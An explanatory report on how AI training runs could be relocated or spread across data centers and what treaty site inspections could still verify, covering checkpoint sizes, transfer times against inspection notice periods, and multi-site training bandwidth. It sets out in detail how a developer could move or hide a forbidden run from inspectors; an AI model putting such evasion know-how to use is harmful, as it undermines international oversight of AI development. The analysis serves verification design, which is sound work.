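# Moving or Spreading an AI Training Run Across Data Centers, and What Site Inspections Can Still Verify

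## Training runs, sites and inspections

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, put their power demand well above 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use. Because runs this large are hard to hide, people who want governments to limit AI training by treaty tend to propose inspecting data centers, much as inspectors have visited nuclear and chemical plants for decades.

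A training run is easier to move than a centrifuge hall, though. The chips work on a set of numbers that people can copy to another building, and chips in several buildings can work on them at once. An inspector who visits one site (any data center or other facility that holds AI chips) may find only an innocent-looking part of a forbidden run, or may arrive after the run has moved.

### One training step

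A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to get an output. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The parameters start out random, so the predictions are useless at first. Training improves the predictions by repeating a short cycle, called a step, perhaps hundreds of thousands of times.

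In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model and compare its predictions with the tokens that actually came next. The comparison produces a single number, the loss, which is high when the predictions are bad. The chips then work backwards through the calculation to find, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. These slopes make up the gradient. Finally, a procedure called the optimizer shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

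A single batch gives a noisy gradient, so the optimizer needs some memory of earlier ones. Adam, long the standard optimizer for large models, keeps two running averages per parameter. Write g for a parameter's current gradient, a for the running average of g, and b for the running average of its square. With typical settings, and leaving out some small corrections, one step does this:

```
a ← 0.9 a + 0.1 g
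b ← 0.999 b + 0.001 g²
parameter ← parameter − r × a / √b
```

Here r is a small step size that the developer chooses. Using a finished model requires only its parameters. Continuing its training without disruption also requires the averages a and b for every parameter, and a record of how far the run had got through its data, which takes negligible space. The parameters and averages together are the training state, and a saved copy of it is a checkpoint. Developers routinely save checkpoints so that they don't have to restart training from the beginning when chips fail.

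A common way of storing all this takes 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for a working copy of the parameter, 4 for a more precise copy, and 4 for each of the two averages. A model with one trillion parameters has a training state of 14 terabytes. The examples from here on use that model and assume each training step takes ten seconds.

The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Training a standard model, in which every parameter is used in every prediction, takes about six operations per parameter per token. Training the example model on ten trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10^12 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

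One copy of the model would take far too long to process all that text, so developers use data parallelism. They train several copies, or replicas, at the same time, each on its own share of the batch. With k replicas and equal shares, each replica computes a gradient, giving g1 to gk. Before any parameters change, the replicas exchange these gradients and take the mean, (g1 + … + gk)/k. Because the loss for a batch is itself a mean over the texts in it, this mean gradient equals the one a single machine would compute from the whole batch, up to rounding. All the replicas then make the same update, so they stay identical.

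This arithmetic does not depend on location, so the finished parameters would in principle be the same whether the replicas were in one hall or in k different cities. An inspector therefore cannot tell from the finished model how many sites were used. Each replica of the example model must share a trillion gradient entries every ten seconds. Specialised cabling can handle that traffic inside a data center, but over longer distances it is a serious burden, which low-communication methods reduce by synchronising far less often.

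Each replica also needs a good deal of hardware. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of AI computing capacity, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. A site therefore needs about 175 of them just to hold the 14 terabytes of a whole replica of the example model in its chips' own memory, and training takes up more. Developers can split a replica among sites, but the sites then have to exchange data during each step as well as at the end.

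### What an inspector could be asked to establish

How much a site inspection can verify depends on the rule being enforced. If the rule bans training runs above a compute threshold, meaning a fixed total of FLOP, the inspector has to show that no such run took place, but a visit covers only one site and a run can span several. Suppose the threshold is 10^24 FLOP and someone divides a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP evenly among four sites. Each site performs 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so an inspector with a perfect record of every operation at one site would still find a total below the threshold. This is true whether the sites work simultaneously or one after another. A ban on particular training methods is easier to check if the forbidden code runs at every participating site, because finding it at one is enough to show a violation.

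A cap on total compute limits how much computing a country or company may have or use. To check compliance, inspectors count chips, identify their type and perhaps estimate how heavily they have been used. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes something close to this, in which the custodians of AI hardware report their computation figures to an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which can lower the limit as algorithms improve. Dividing a run among sites does not change the total as long as every site is counted, but one site's figure alone cannot show that the cap has been met.

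Rules may also set conditions on permitted training. The developer declares a run, and the inspector checks whether the code is the approved version, whether the developer carried out the promised safety tests, and whether the operation count roughly matches the declaration. This is the easiest case for an inspector, who has something definite to check and a developer who is at least outwardly cooperating. But confirming the declared run provides little evidence about whether there is an undeclared one elsewhere.

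Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, make a related distinction between unauthorised data centers and unauthorised training runs. Visits are well suited to checking data centers, since inspectors can assess a facility's size and compare its hardware with what the parties agreed. They think that detecting a forbidden run inside a permitted facility would probably require chips that log their own activity. Measuring electricity use gives a rough estimate of how many operations a facility has performed, but it may be accurate enough to catch only large violations.

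The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists what outsiders could verify now or soon: the amount of compute and its division between training and inference (running a finished model for users), the location of the hardware, the source of the training data, and compliance with testing protocols. Verifying a cap requires knowing the amount of compute and its location, while information about data and testing helps verify compliance with conditions. Verifying a ban depends on the division between training and inference, and also on adding up one run's operations across every site that contributed to it, which is harder to do through a site visit.

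### Relocation and spreading

Relocation means stopping a run at one site and continuing it at another from a checkpoint. Spreading means training one model at several sites at the same time. The two leave different evidence for inspectors, although discussions of evasion often conflate them.

If a developer relocates a training run, the whole run is at one site at any moment. Inspectors who visit that site on the right day can find all of it, but on another day they would find the chips doing something else. The link between the sites has to carry 14 terabytes per move for the example model and can sit idle the rest of the time. The new site may also be abroad. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers could rent capacity in another jurisdiction to get around checks that depend on knowing where the hardware is. If the developer spreads the run instead, inspectors could find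 part of it at any participating site for as long as it lasts, and the sites must keep communicating. A developer could also do both, for instance by dropping one site from a spread run and adding another.

Spreading itself comes in two forms, which Kryś and colleagues complain that policy discussions conflate. They reserve "distributed training" for a run at several distant sites under one coordinating entity. (The term used to mean training on more than one chip, which now describes every large run.) "Decentralised training" is their name for a run in which many contributors supply the computing and no central entity coordinates them. They sort examples by the number of parties and the number of places:

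- xAI's Grok 3 had one party and one place.
- OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had one party and several data centers.
- INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion parameters that the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet, had many contributors on different continents.
- They know of no example with many parties in one place.

Companies spread runs because it is hard to get enough electricity at a single location, and the largest runs are projected to need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. The decentralised projects aim to produce models that no large company controls. Full decentralisation was still an aspiration in mid-2025. Even in a network of volunteers, a single server may do the synchronising, or an organisation may assign the work and keep track of the machines.

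For an agreement between states, distributed training looks like the more pressing case, because a government or a large company already has the chips, the sites and the authority to direct them. Inspectors would also have somebody to question, whereas a truly decentralised run would have no such party and no obvious way to shut it down. In both cases the computation still has to happen somewhere. Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication training changes how people can use computing power without reducing how much of it they need.

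### The most detailed proposal

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a full draft treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and a Coalition Technical Body would do the monitoring.

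The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition doesn't mention location, so a run spread across ten sites is still one run. The draft would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP. Some models that existed in 2025 had already used more than that, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24, and the example model would reach the limit after only about 170 billion tokens. Further training of an existing model, which the draft calls post-training, has a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP. This limit is lower because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many with parameters that anyone can download. No treaty can stop people from using those models, but it might stop them from making large modifications.

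For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must submit code, data and an estimate of the total FLOP beforehand, use only methods on an approved list, and hand over checkpoints on request. American and Chinese inspectors, "physically present at the training facility", must approve the run in writing. The singular "facility" seems to assume that a run takes place at one site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP have no oversight. The draft also lets the coalition's Executive Council limit how many AI chips are made worldwide each year, a measure related to the total cap.

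The coalition needs to know where the chips are to know where such runs could happen. Each party would gather every "covered chip cluster" into declared facilities within 120 days and update its register of them at least every 90 days. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) quotes the original definition, which covered any cluster with a computing capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Chips counted as one cluster if they were physically together, if the total bandwidth between their host machines exceeded 25 Gbit/s, or if their owner had networked them to run workloads together.

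The bandwidth figure was a compromise, set well below the speed of the links inside AI clusters but above almost any internet connection outside a data center, so that ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. For the size limit, Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. One small undeclared cluster is therefore not a great worry by itself. But a hundred such clusters could do those two years of work in about a week if someone could get them to train one model without losing much efficiency.

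The words "networked to perform workloads together" already covered that case, but MIRI concedes in a later post that the ban could be hard to enforce, because someone caught with one small group of chips could deny that it belonged to anything larger. MIRI has since added a memory limit to the definition. The draft also restricts research into distributed and decentralised methods that would let developers work outside monitored facilities.

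This draft provides for two kinds of inspection. Declared facilities accept continuous verification, which can include resident inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and re-running declared work to check that the results match. Suspected sites are subject to challenge inspections at short notice, with a limit of 20 a year in any one party's territory. The host country must grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, but a model checkpoint can also be sent out over a network cable. A challenge inspection requires consensus in the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could apparently block an inspection on its own territory.

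### Where things stand in December 2026

No international agreement in force gives anyone the right to inspect an AI data center. The closest the United States and China have come is an agreement to talk. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a meeting due in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The two governments' wording, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical on both points and does not mention site visits. In November, the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that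 will work.

Wider agreement looks distant. Digital Journal's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) covers the American president's speech to the UN General Assembly in September. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called that same week for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body, though their call provides no inspectors.

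Most recently, American AI companies have promised minimum oversight standards by 31 January 2027 and an external auditor to verify the safety of their models, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik citing the White House. This is a domestic commitment, and an auditor hired by the companies is very different from a foreign inspector with a right of entry. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not yet exist, and as of autumn 2026 there is little sign that this has changed.

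## Copying a checkpoint to another facility

To relocate a run, the developer saves a checkpoint at the old site, transfers it, loads it at the new one, redistributes its contents over the chips there, and resumes training at the next step. Everything except the long-distance transfer is routine, because chip failures often force developers to restart from a checkpoint. Meta's cluster of 16,000 chips had 419 failures during the 54 days it spent training the Llama 3 models, according to MLCommons, an industry body that runs AI hardware benchmarks. A developer working at that scale therefore stops and restarts training nearly eight times a day.

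### What a checkpoint contains

In *TierCheck* (2026), a paper on saving large training runs, the standard setup takes the same 14 bytes per parameter as the example model, whose checkpoint consists almost entirely of four large arrays of numbers:

| Contents | Bytes per parameter | Example model |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the parameters (16-bit) | 2 | 2 TB |
| Precise copy of the parameters (32-bit) | 4 | 4 TB |
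| Running average of the gradient | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 | 4 TB |
| Step count, position in the data, random-number state, settings | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

Some developers save less than this by leaving out the working copy, which software can rebuild after loading by rounding the numbers in the precise copy. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes training software from the Allen Institute for AI that does this. One of the team's checkpoints, from step 10,000 of a model with 166.7 billion parameters, takes up 2.0 terabytes, or about 12 bytes per parameter.

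Other figures are a little higher. The MLCommons storage benchmark imitates the Llama 3 models, with checkpoints of 105 gigabytes for 8 billion parameters, 912 gigabytes for 70 billion and 5.29 terabytes for 405 billion, or about 13 bytes per parameter in each case. MLCommons extrapolates to 15 terabytes for a trillion parameters, though the table in its *Benchmark Suite Results* lists 18. Lockwood, who writes about storage for large computers, uses 16 bytes per parameter as a rule of thumb. A full checkpoint of the example model might then be 12 to 18 terabytes, which changes the transfer times below by less than a third.

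Developers can also shrink the checkpoint. Muon, a newer optimizer than Adam, keeps one running average per parameter instead of two, which saves 4 bytes for each parameter trained with it. *BitSnap* (2025) reports compressing the 16-bit parameters 16-fold and the optimizer's numbers twofold, partly by storing values less precisely. If those ratios held for the example model, its checkpoint would be about 6 terabytes. Inspectors should therefore treat 14 terabytes as a typical size, not a minimum.

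Lockwood also points out that a checkpoint's size depends on the model, not the cluster. For the same model, a run on 100,000 chips produces a checkpoint no larger than a run on 1,000. The checkpoint doesn't grow during training, so it is 14 terabytes after the first hour and still 14 terabytes after months.

### Transfer times

Link speeds are in bits per second and file sizes in bytes. There are eight bits in a byte, so:

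```
time in seconds = 8 × bytes ÷ bandwidth in bits per second
```

The example checkpoint is 14 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.12 × 10^14 bits. A 10 Gbit/s link transfers it in 11,200 seconds, a little over three hours. The table gives the times for other links and for the working copy of the parameters alone.

| Bandwidth | Full checkpoint (14 TB) | Parameters alone (2 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 13 days | 44 hours |
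| 1 Gbit/s | 31 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 10 Gbit/s | 3.1 hours | 27 minutes |
| 25 Gbit/s | 75 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 100 Gbit/s | 19 minutes | under 3 minutes |

Real transfers are somewhat slower, since no link delivers its full rated speed to one user. The 25 Gbit/s row matters because MIRI's draft treaty uses that speed as the threshold for counting two groups of chips as one cluster. Two groups could stay below the threshold and still transfer a whole run between them in little more than an hour.

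Saving a checkpoint takes much less time than sending it to another facility. *Optimizing checkpoint bandwidth for LLM training*, a study of 40 production runs by the storage vendor VAST Data, found checkpoint write speeds of 50 to 200 gigabytes per second. At those speeds, saving 14 terabytes would take one to five minutes.

Even if training stops for the whole transfer, the developer loses little time. Suppose the example run, on ten trillion tokens, lasts 100 days. One move over a 10 Gbit/s link then adds about 0.1% to the run's length, and a move every week adds about 2%. At 100 Mbit/s, a single move adds 13%.

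Training doesn't have to stop for that long, either. The developer can send a checkpoint while the run continues, then send another as soon as the first has arrived. Nearly every parameter changes at every step, so the copy at the second site is always out of date. The newest complete copy would be between 75 and 150 minutes old over a 25 Gbit/s link, and between 31 and 62 hours old over a 1 Gbit/s link. If the first site suddenly had to stop, the developer would lose that much progress but could resume elsewhere almost at once. An inspector therefore can't assume that the run has to stay at its old site for the length of a transfer. Traffic can also be disguised, so a link that seems little used is weak evidence that nothing has been sent.

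The two-terabyte column is enough for anyone who only wants to use the model, and it may also be enough to continue training. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes the optimizer's numbers as essential to a successful restart, which is correct for an exact continuation. But developers routinely fine-tune downloaded models from the parameters alone, letting the optimizer build new averages. With the settings given earlier, the slower average mostly reflects the last thousand steps or so, which is under three hours of training at ten seconds per step. Restarting without the optimizer's numbers would probably set the run back temporarily, and the precision removed by rounding would be lost. Someone with a slow link and little time before an inspection might well accept those losses.

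### Carrying it by hand

A 14-terabyte checkpoint fits on a single large data-center drive, but writing it at 3 gigabytes per second takes 78 minutes. Splitting it among eight drives cuts that to about ten minutes, plus another ten to read it at the other end. With a four-hour car journey in between, the whole transfer takes about 4 hours and 20 minutes, equivalent to a steady 7 Gbit/s. With a twelve-hour flight, the rate is about 2.5 Gbit/s, still faster than a 1 Gbit/s line. Restrictions on network links don't prevent this kind of transfer, but the journey adds a delay however fast the drives are, and someone has to carry them out of the building.

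### Why the training data can go first

At about 4 bytes per token, the example run's ten trillion tokens of text take up 40 terabytes, more than the checkpoint. But the developer normally chooses the text before training starts and doesn't change it, so a second site can receive its copy weeks ahead, over a slow link if necessary. To track the text, the checkpoint needs only a list of the data files and the run's position in them, which is what Tao and colleagues save. If the second site has the same files in the same order, it can resume at the next unread text.

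The receiving facility could even continue the run without an advance copy of the training text. A 100-day run at ten seconds per step has 864,000 steps, each using about 11.6 million tokens, or 46 megabytes of text. Streaming that text during training would take about 37 Mbit/s, less than many home internet connections provide.

### How much warning inspectors have had to give

Existing treaties require notice because states do not want foreigners arriving unannounced at sensitive sites. The periods vary a good deal.

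The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets one state request a challenge inspection in another. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country. It must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival. With the 12 hours' notice, five days can pass between learning the location and letting anyone in. Declared facilities get less time. Inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours, and the briefing usually takes no more than three, which makes 39 hours with the notice. Routine visits to plants that handle chemicals in the middle of the convention's three risk categories require at least 48 hours' notice.

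Nuclear inspectors can move faster. The Additional Protocol, an agreement, gives the IAEA wider access than its ordinary inspections do. Its 1997 model text, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book* chapter on the IAEA (2026), requires the agency to give at least 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already at a site for another purpose, they can ask to see any other place on it with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. A US Department of Energy fact sheet (2021) gives the same two periods.

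Dividing the size of the checkpoint by each period gives the bandwidth that would just be enough to send all of it after the warning arrives:

| Period | Length | Bandwidth needed for 14 TB |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA, inspectors already on the site | 2 hours | 15.6 Gbit/s |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection, notice before arrival in the country | 12 hours | 2.6 Gbit/s |
| IAEA, other visits | 24 hours | 1.3 Gbit/s |
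| Chemical weapons challenge inspection, longest wait at a declared facility | 39 hours | 0.8 Gbit/s |
| Chemical weapons routine inspection | 48 hours | 0.65 Gbit/s |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection, longest wait for access | 120 hours | 0.26 Gbit/s |

A 10 Gbit/s link is fast enough to copy the checkpoint before inspectors arrive in every case except the two-hour one, and a developer who has been sending copies all along hardly needs the warning. MIRI's draft provides for access within 24 hours, which is no stricter on notice than the Additional Protocol.

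Measures to secure a site during the wait are also poorly suited to checkpoints. In a chemical weapons challenge inspection, the team logs and photographs vehicles leaving the site and may inspect some of them, but people and personal passenger vehicles leaving are exempt. That exemption may be tolerable for a tanker of nerve agent, but someone could carry out a checkpoint on a drive in a coat pocket. The MIRI draft would close this gap by letting officials search people too.

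New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed 18 inspections a year. Wasil and colleagues see its short, structured visits, in which inspectors counted warheads on missiles and weapons on bombers, as a possible model for data centers. But those weapons were physical objects, which can't be sent over a network as a checkpoint can. The treaty also showed that a notice period is useless if the host refuses entry. The US State Department (2025) reported that Russia had failed to facilitate inspections since 2022, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026) observe in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that the two countries now have no agreed limit on such weapons for the first time in decades.

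Shortening the notice before an inspection helps only to a limited extent, because even two hours is ample time to copy a checkpoint over a fast link. START I, New START's predecessor, may be a more promising precedent because it provided for continuous monitoring of certain facilities, and inspectors who are already on site give no warning.

### Finding somewhere to run it

Copying the example model's 14-terabyte checkpoint is easy compared with equipping the destination to resume training from it. The destination needs enough chips to hold the whole training state (at least 175 H100s), fast connections between them, and power and cooling. To train at the same pace as before, it needs about as much computing capacity as the original site.

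The example run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-days, or 7,000 H100s for 100 days, if each chip runs at half its peak speed, as Scher and colleagues assumed in the MIRI draft. A developer with only 700 free chips could continue the run at a tenth of the pace, but at that pace the full run would take 1,000 days.

Keeping 7,000 H100s idle in case of an inspection would cost around $220 million and double the hardware bill, based on MIRI's figure of $500,000 for 16 H100-equivalents, or about $31,000 per chip. If the chips lose their value over five years, which may be a generous assumption, that comes to $44 million a year, or $12 million over the 100-day run. The building and the grid connection are extra. Several sites could share one reserve. If one of S equal sites is kept empty, 1/S of the chips are idle, so a group of ten would leave a tenth of its chips unused. That reserve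 can take in only one displaced run at a time.

Runs near the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP need far less hardware. Tao and colleagues tested a mixture-of-experts model with 1.2 trillion parameters on 512 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. In such a model, each token passes through only a small part of the network, here about 58 billion parameters. Each token takes much less computation than in the example model, but the checkpoint still has to include all 1.2 trillion parameters, or 14.4 terabytes at 12 bytes each. At the speed they measured, 858 trillion useful operations per second per chip, the cluster would reach 10^24 FLOP in 26 days. Real training would be somewhat slower, because they assigned tokens to parts of the network at random. A B300 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so 512 of them count as nearly 1,200 H100-equivalents and would cost about $37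 million at the price above. A state could easily afford a spare hall of that size, but would have difficulty keeping it out of the register of chips.

A developer can do without the reserve by displacing lawful work. The run takes over chips that were serving users or training a permitted model, and the cost is whatever that work was worth. For a short stay this is much cheaper. Three days on 7,000 chips is 21,000 chip-days, or about $360,000 of hardware time at the same price and five-year life, though customers would probably have paid more for it. The number of chips in the country and their total computing capacity stay the same, so inspectors who check only those two figures would see nothing unusual. To detect the run, they would have to notice that some lawful work was missing.

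That may be hard to spot from activity alone, since shifting chips between jobs is becoming normal. *Direct Model State Migration for Elastic Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system for clusters that share chips between training and inference. When the number of chips available to a training job changes, the system moves the job's state directly from chip to chip in seconds, without writing a checkpoint to storage. A facility that works this way constantly changes its mix of jobs for ordinary commercial reasons, so re-running samples of the declared work, as the MIRI draft proposes, would be a better test than watching for sudden changes.

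If inspectors come for three days and leave, the developer does not need another facility. The simplest response is to save the run, wait and restart it in the same place, which delays a 100-day run by 3%. When inspectors stay for weeks or return often, the developer needs a second set of chips elsewhere, which is another reason to prefer a lasting presence to occasional visits.

### Resuming on different chips

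The destination will rarely have the same number of chips in the same arrangement, but changing the number is a solved or nearly solved problem. During training, the software splits the large arrays into pieces and spreads them over the chips. Tao and colleagues label each saved piece by its position in the whole array, regardless of which chip held it. When the run restarts, each new chip collects the pieces it needs, and the software rebuilds the 16-bit working copy. They describe this mechanism but don't report a measured restart on a changed layout. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) instead uses a separate conversion step to reshape the optimizer's pieces before training resumes on a different number of chips.

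Training on fewer chips takes longer, but it need not affect what the model learns, because the developer can keep the batch the same and give each replica a larger share of it.

Changing the type of chip takes more preparation. The AMD work stores ordinary 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, just as runs on Nvidia hardware do, so nothing in the file ties it to one maker. But large runs depend on code that engineers have tuned for a particular chip and network, and the developer would need a working version for the other maker's chips before the move. Small differences in rounding would also make the parameters develop slightly differently. That shouldn't harm the model, but it would complicate any attempt to check the run by repeating it.

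Moving to an older chip from the same maker is easier, though the run may not fit in memory. The 1.2-trillion-parameter test used an 8-bit number format that B300s support and H100s do not. The checkpoint doesn't contain the 8-bit values, because the software derives them from the 32-bit copy, so the run could restart from the same file in 16-bit arithmetic. In a smaller benchmark on four B300s, the 8-bit format made training about 21% faster. A run that moved to H100s would lose that advantage on top of the 2.3-fold difference in peak speed. Memory is a tighter limit than speed. An H100 has less than a third of a B300's memory, and the test already had to discard and recalculate some intermediate results to fit on 512 chips. The older site would need more than three times as many chips to hold the same run.

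## Training at several sites in lockstep over dedicated fibre

The simplest way to spread a run is synchronous multi-site training, where all sites exchange gradients at every training step. Each site normally holds at least one complete copy of the model. Chips at the same site average their gradients first, so each site sends out only one set, however many chips it has. The sites then average these sets, and no site can begin the next step until it has the result.

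The sites can differ in size. A developer can match each site's share of the batch to its computing capacity, so that all the sites finish at about the same time, and weight each site's gradients by its share. If one site is late, the others wait. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that one slow part of the system leaves all the other chips idle.

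### Bandwidth

Suppose two sites train the example model and send their gradients as 16-bit numbers. Each site has to send 16 bits for each of the trillion parameters every ten seconds:

```
16 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10 seconds = 1.6 × 10^12 bits per second = 1.6 Tbit/s
```

The same amount flows the other way. A 10 Gbit/s link can move the whole run elsewhere in about three hours, but it would need 27 minutes to carry the gradients for a single step. At that rate, the example run's 864,000 steps would take 44 years.

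Even 1.6 Tbit/s is optimistic, because it assumes that the exchange can fill the whole step. At the start of a step, the chips pass text through the model's layers in order and have no gradients to send yet. They then compute the gradients from the last layer back to the first, and can send each layer's gradients while they work on the remaining layers. If the exchange didn't overlap with computation at all and the developer accepted a 5% slowdown, it would have to fit into half a second, which would require 32 Tbit/s. A real run would probably need a bandwidth between these two figures.

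Adding sites barely changes the load on each link. Three or more sites can form a ring. Pieces of the gradient travel round it in both directions, collecting each site's contribution, and the finished averages then travel on to every site. With k sites, each link carries (k − 1)/k of a full set of gradients each way, so a ten-site run of the example model needs 1.44 Tbit/s per link. Someone who measured the traffic on one link could not tell how many sites were taking part.

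Smaller models need proportionally less bandwidth. The MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 91 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb. If each training step takes ten seconds, sending that model's gradients between sites requires only about 150 Gbit/s.

### Distance

Light in glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which gives a delay of 5 microseconds per kilometre. A round trip between sites 1,000 km apart therefore takes 10 milliseconds, which adds 0.1% to a ten-second training step. Between sites on opposite sides of the world, 20,000 km apart, it would add 2%. Bandwidth limits a run that synchronises once per step much more than distance does.

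Lost data delays a transfer more over long distances, because the sender learns of the loss only after a round trip. In *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering*, Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues (2026) simulated two sites with 32 chips each and a delay of 5 milliseconds between them. When long-distance traffic arrived during a burst of local traffic, the receiving switch ran out of memory and dropped about 91% of it, so the transfer took 32.5 milliseconds instead of 19.8. They propose holding the overflow in spare memory at the destination, which shortened whole training steps by up to about 5% in larger simulations. Developers would want this improvement, but lacking it would not stop them from training this way.

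### Why a replica usually stays at one site

Distance matters much more when a step needs many exchanges one after another. In tensor parallelism, developers split the arithmetic inside every layer among several chips, which typically must combine their results twice per layer on the way forward and twice on the way back. If the example model has 100 layers, that makes 400 exchanges. Between sites 1,000 km apart, these exchanges would add at least two seconds of delay for each portion of the batch, and a step usually has several portions.

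The traffic would also be very large. A trillion-parameter model with 100 layers would pass about 29,000 numbers per token from each layer to the next. With 11.6 million tokens per step and 16 bits per number, one exchange for the whole batch comes to 5.4 trillion bits. The table compares three ways of dividing the example run between two sites.

| What the sites divide | What they exchange | Bandwidth each way |
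|---|---|---|
| The batch (data parallelism) | Gradients, once per step | 1.6 Tbit/s |
| The arithmetic inside every layer (tensor parallelism) | Partial results, 400 times per portion of the batch | about 215 Tbit/s |
| The sequence of layers (pipeline parallelism) | Results at the one point where the model is cut | about 0.5 Tbit/s |

Meta follows the same reasoning. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that joins several nearby buildings. Compared with the delay between chips in the same rack, the delay is 7 times higher across racks, 15 times higher across sections of a building and 30 times higher between buildings. Meta therefore keeps each replica inside one building and sends only gradients between buildings. Each training step takes about 20 seconds.

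Pipeline parallelism, by contrast, splits the model's layers across sites. It needs less bandwidth than exchanging gradients, at least for the example model, but a site holding later layers has to wait for output from the earlier ones. Developers shorten the wait by feeding the batch through in small portions, though some idle time remains. *GeoPipe* (Zhang, 2025) reports an experiment on Huawei's Ascend chips that ran a pipeline between data centers and cut the share of time spent idle by up to 79%. An inspector therefore can't assume that every participating site holds a complete model.

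China Telecom has combined pipeline and data parallelism over 120 km of installed fibre. MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training* reports that a run training a 175-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips kept more than 95% of single-site efficiency. The largest runs now use about a hundred times as many chips. In a field trial that Developing Telecoms covered, the company's software for coordinating computing across regions located faults within seconds and recovered from them within minutes.

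Reinforcement learning is easier to divide between sites. The model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. A separate site can produce the answers; it needs updated parameters from time to time but never computes a gradient. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a test with the training chips in one data center and the answering chips in another. One group of answering chips fetched the new parameters and passed them on locally, so only that group had to wait for the long-distance transfer, for 2.5 seconds instead of 7.8. The answering site runs a finished copy of the model, just as it would to serve customers, so an inspector there might see nothing that looks like training.

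### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

The most thorough public plan for a large run in lockstep is Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, a 2025 study by Sevilla and Troynikov. They asked whether a company that couldn't get 10 gigawatts of electricity in one place could train across many smaller sites. Their plan would put a data center beside each of 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connect the data centers with a 4,800 km ring of fibre.

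The sites would hold about 3.7 million chips and perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, roughly a hundred times as much as the largest run at the time. The model would have 72 trillion parameters and use 4 trillion of them for each token. Epoch AI extrapolated a batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from published research on how large a batch can usefully be, which leaves about five seconds per step. It allowed 250 milliseconds per step for synchronising, so the run would take at most 5% longer even if no communication overlapped with computation.

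A signal takes 24 milliseconds to go round the ring. Sending 16 bits for each of the 72 trillion parameters takes about another 190 milliseconds if every link carries 6 Pbit/s each way. That is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. The total is about 220 milliseconds, just within the limit, and most of it comes from the size of the model rather than the length of the ring.

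The network looks cheap compared with the data centers it would connect. Laying the fibre would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million, against $90 billion to build the data centers and $150 billion for the racks of chips. The estimate doesn't list the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light. At 800 Gbit/s per channel, each link needs 7,500 of them at each end, or 345,000 for the whole ring. Even at an assumed price of $10,000 each, they would add only $3.5 billion, about 4% of the cost of building the data centers, so anyone who can afford the chips can still afford bandwidth on this scale.

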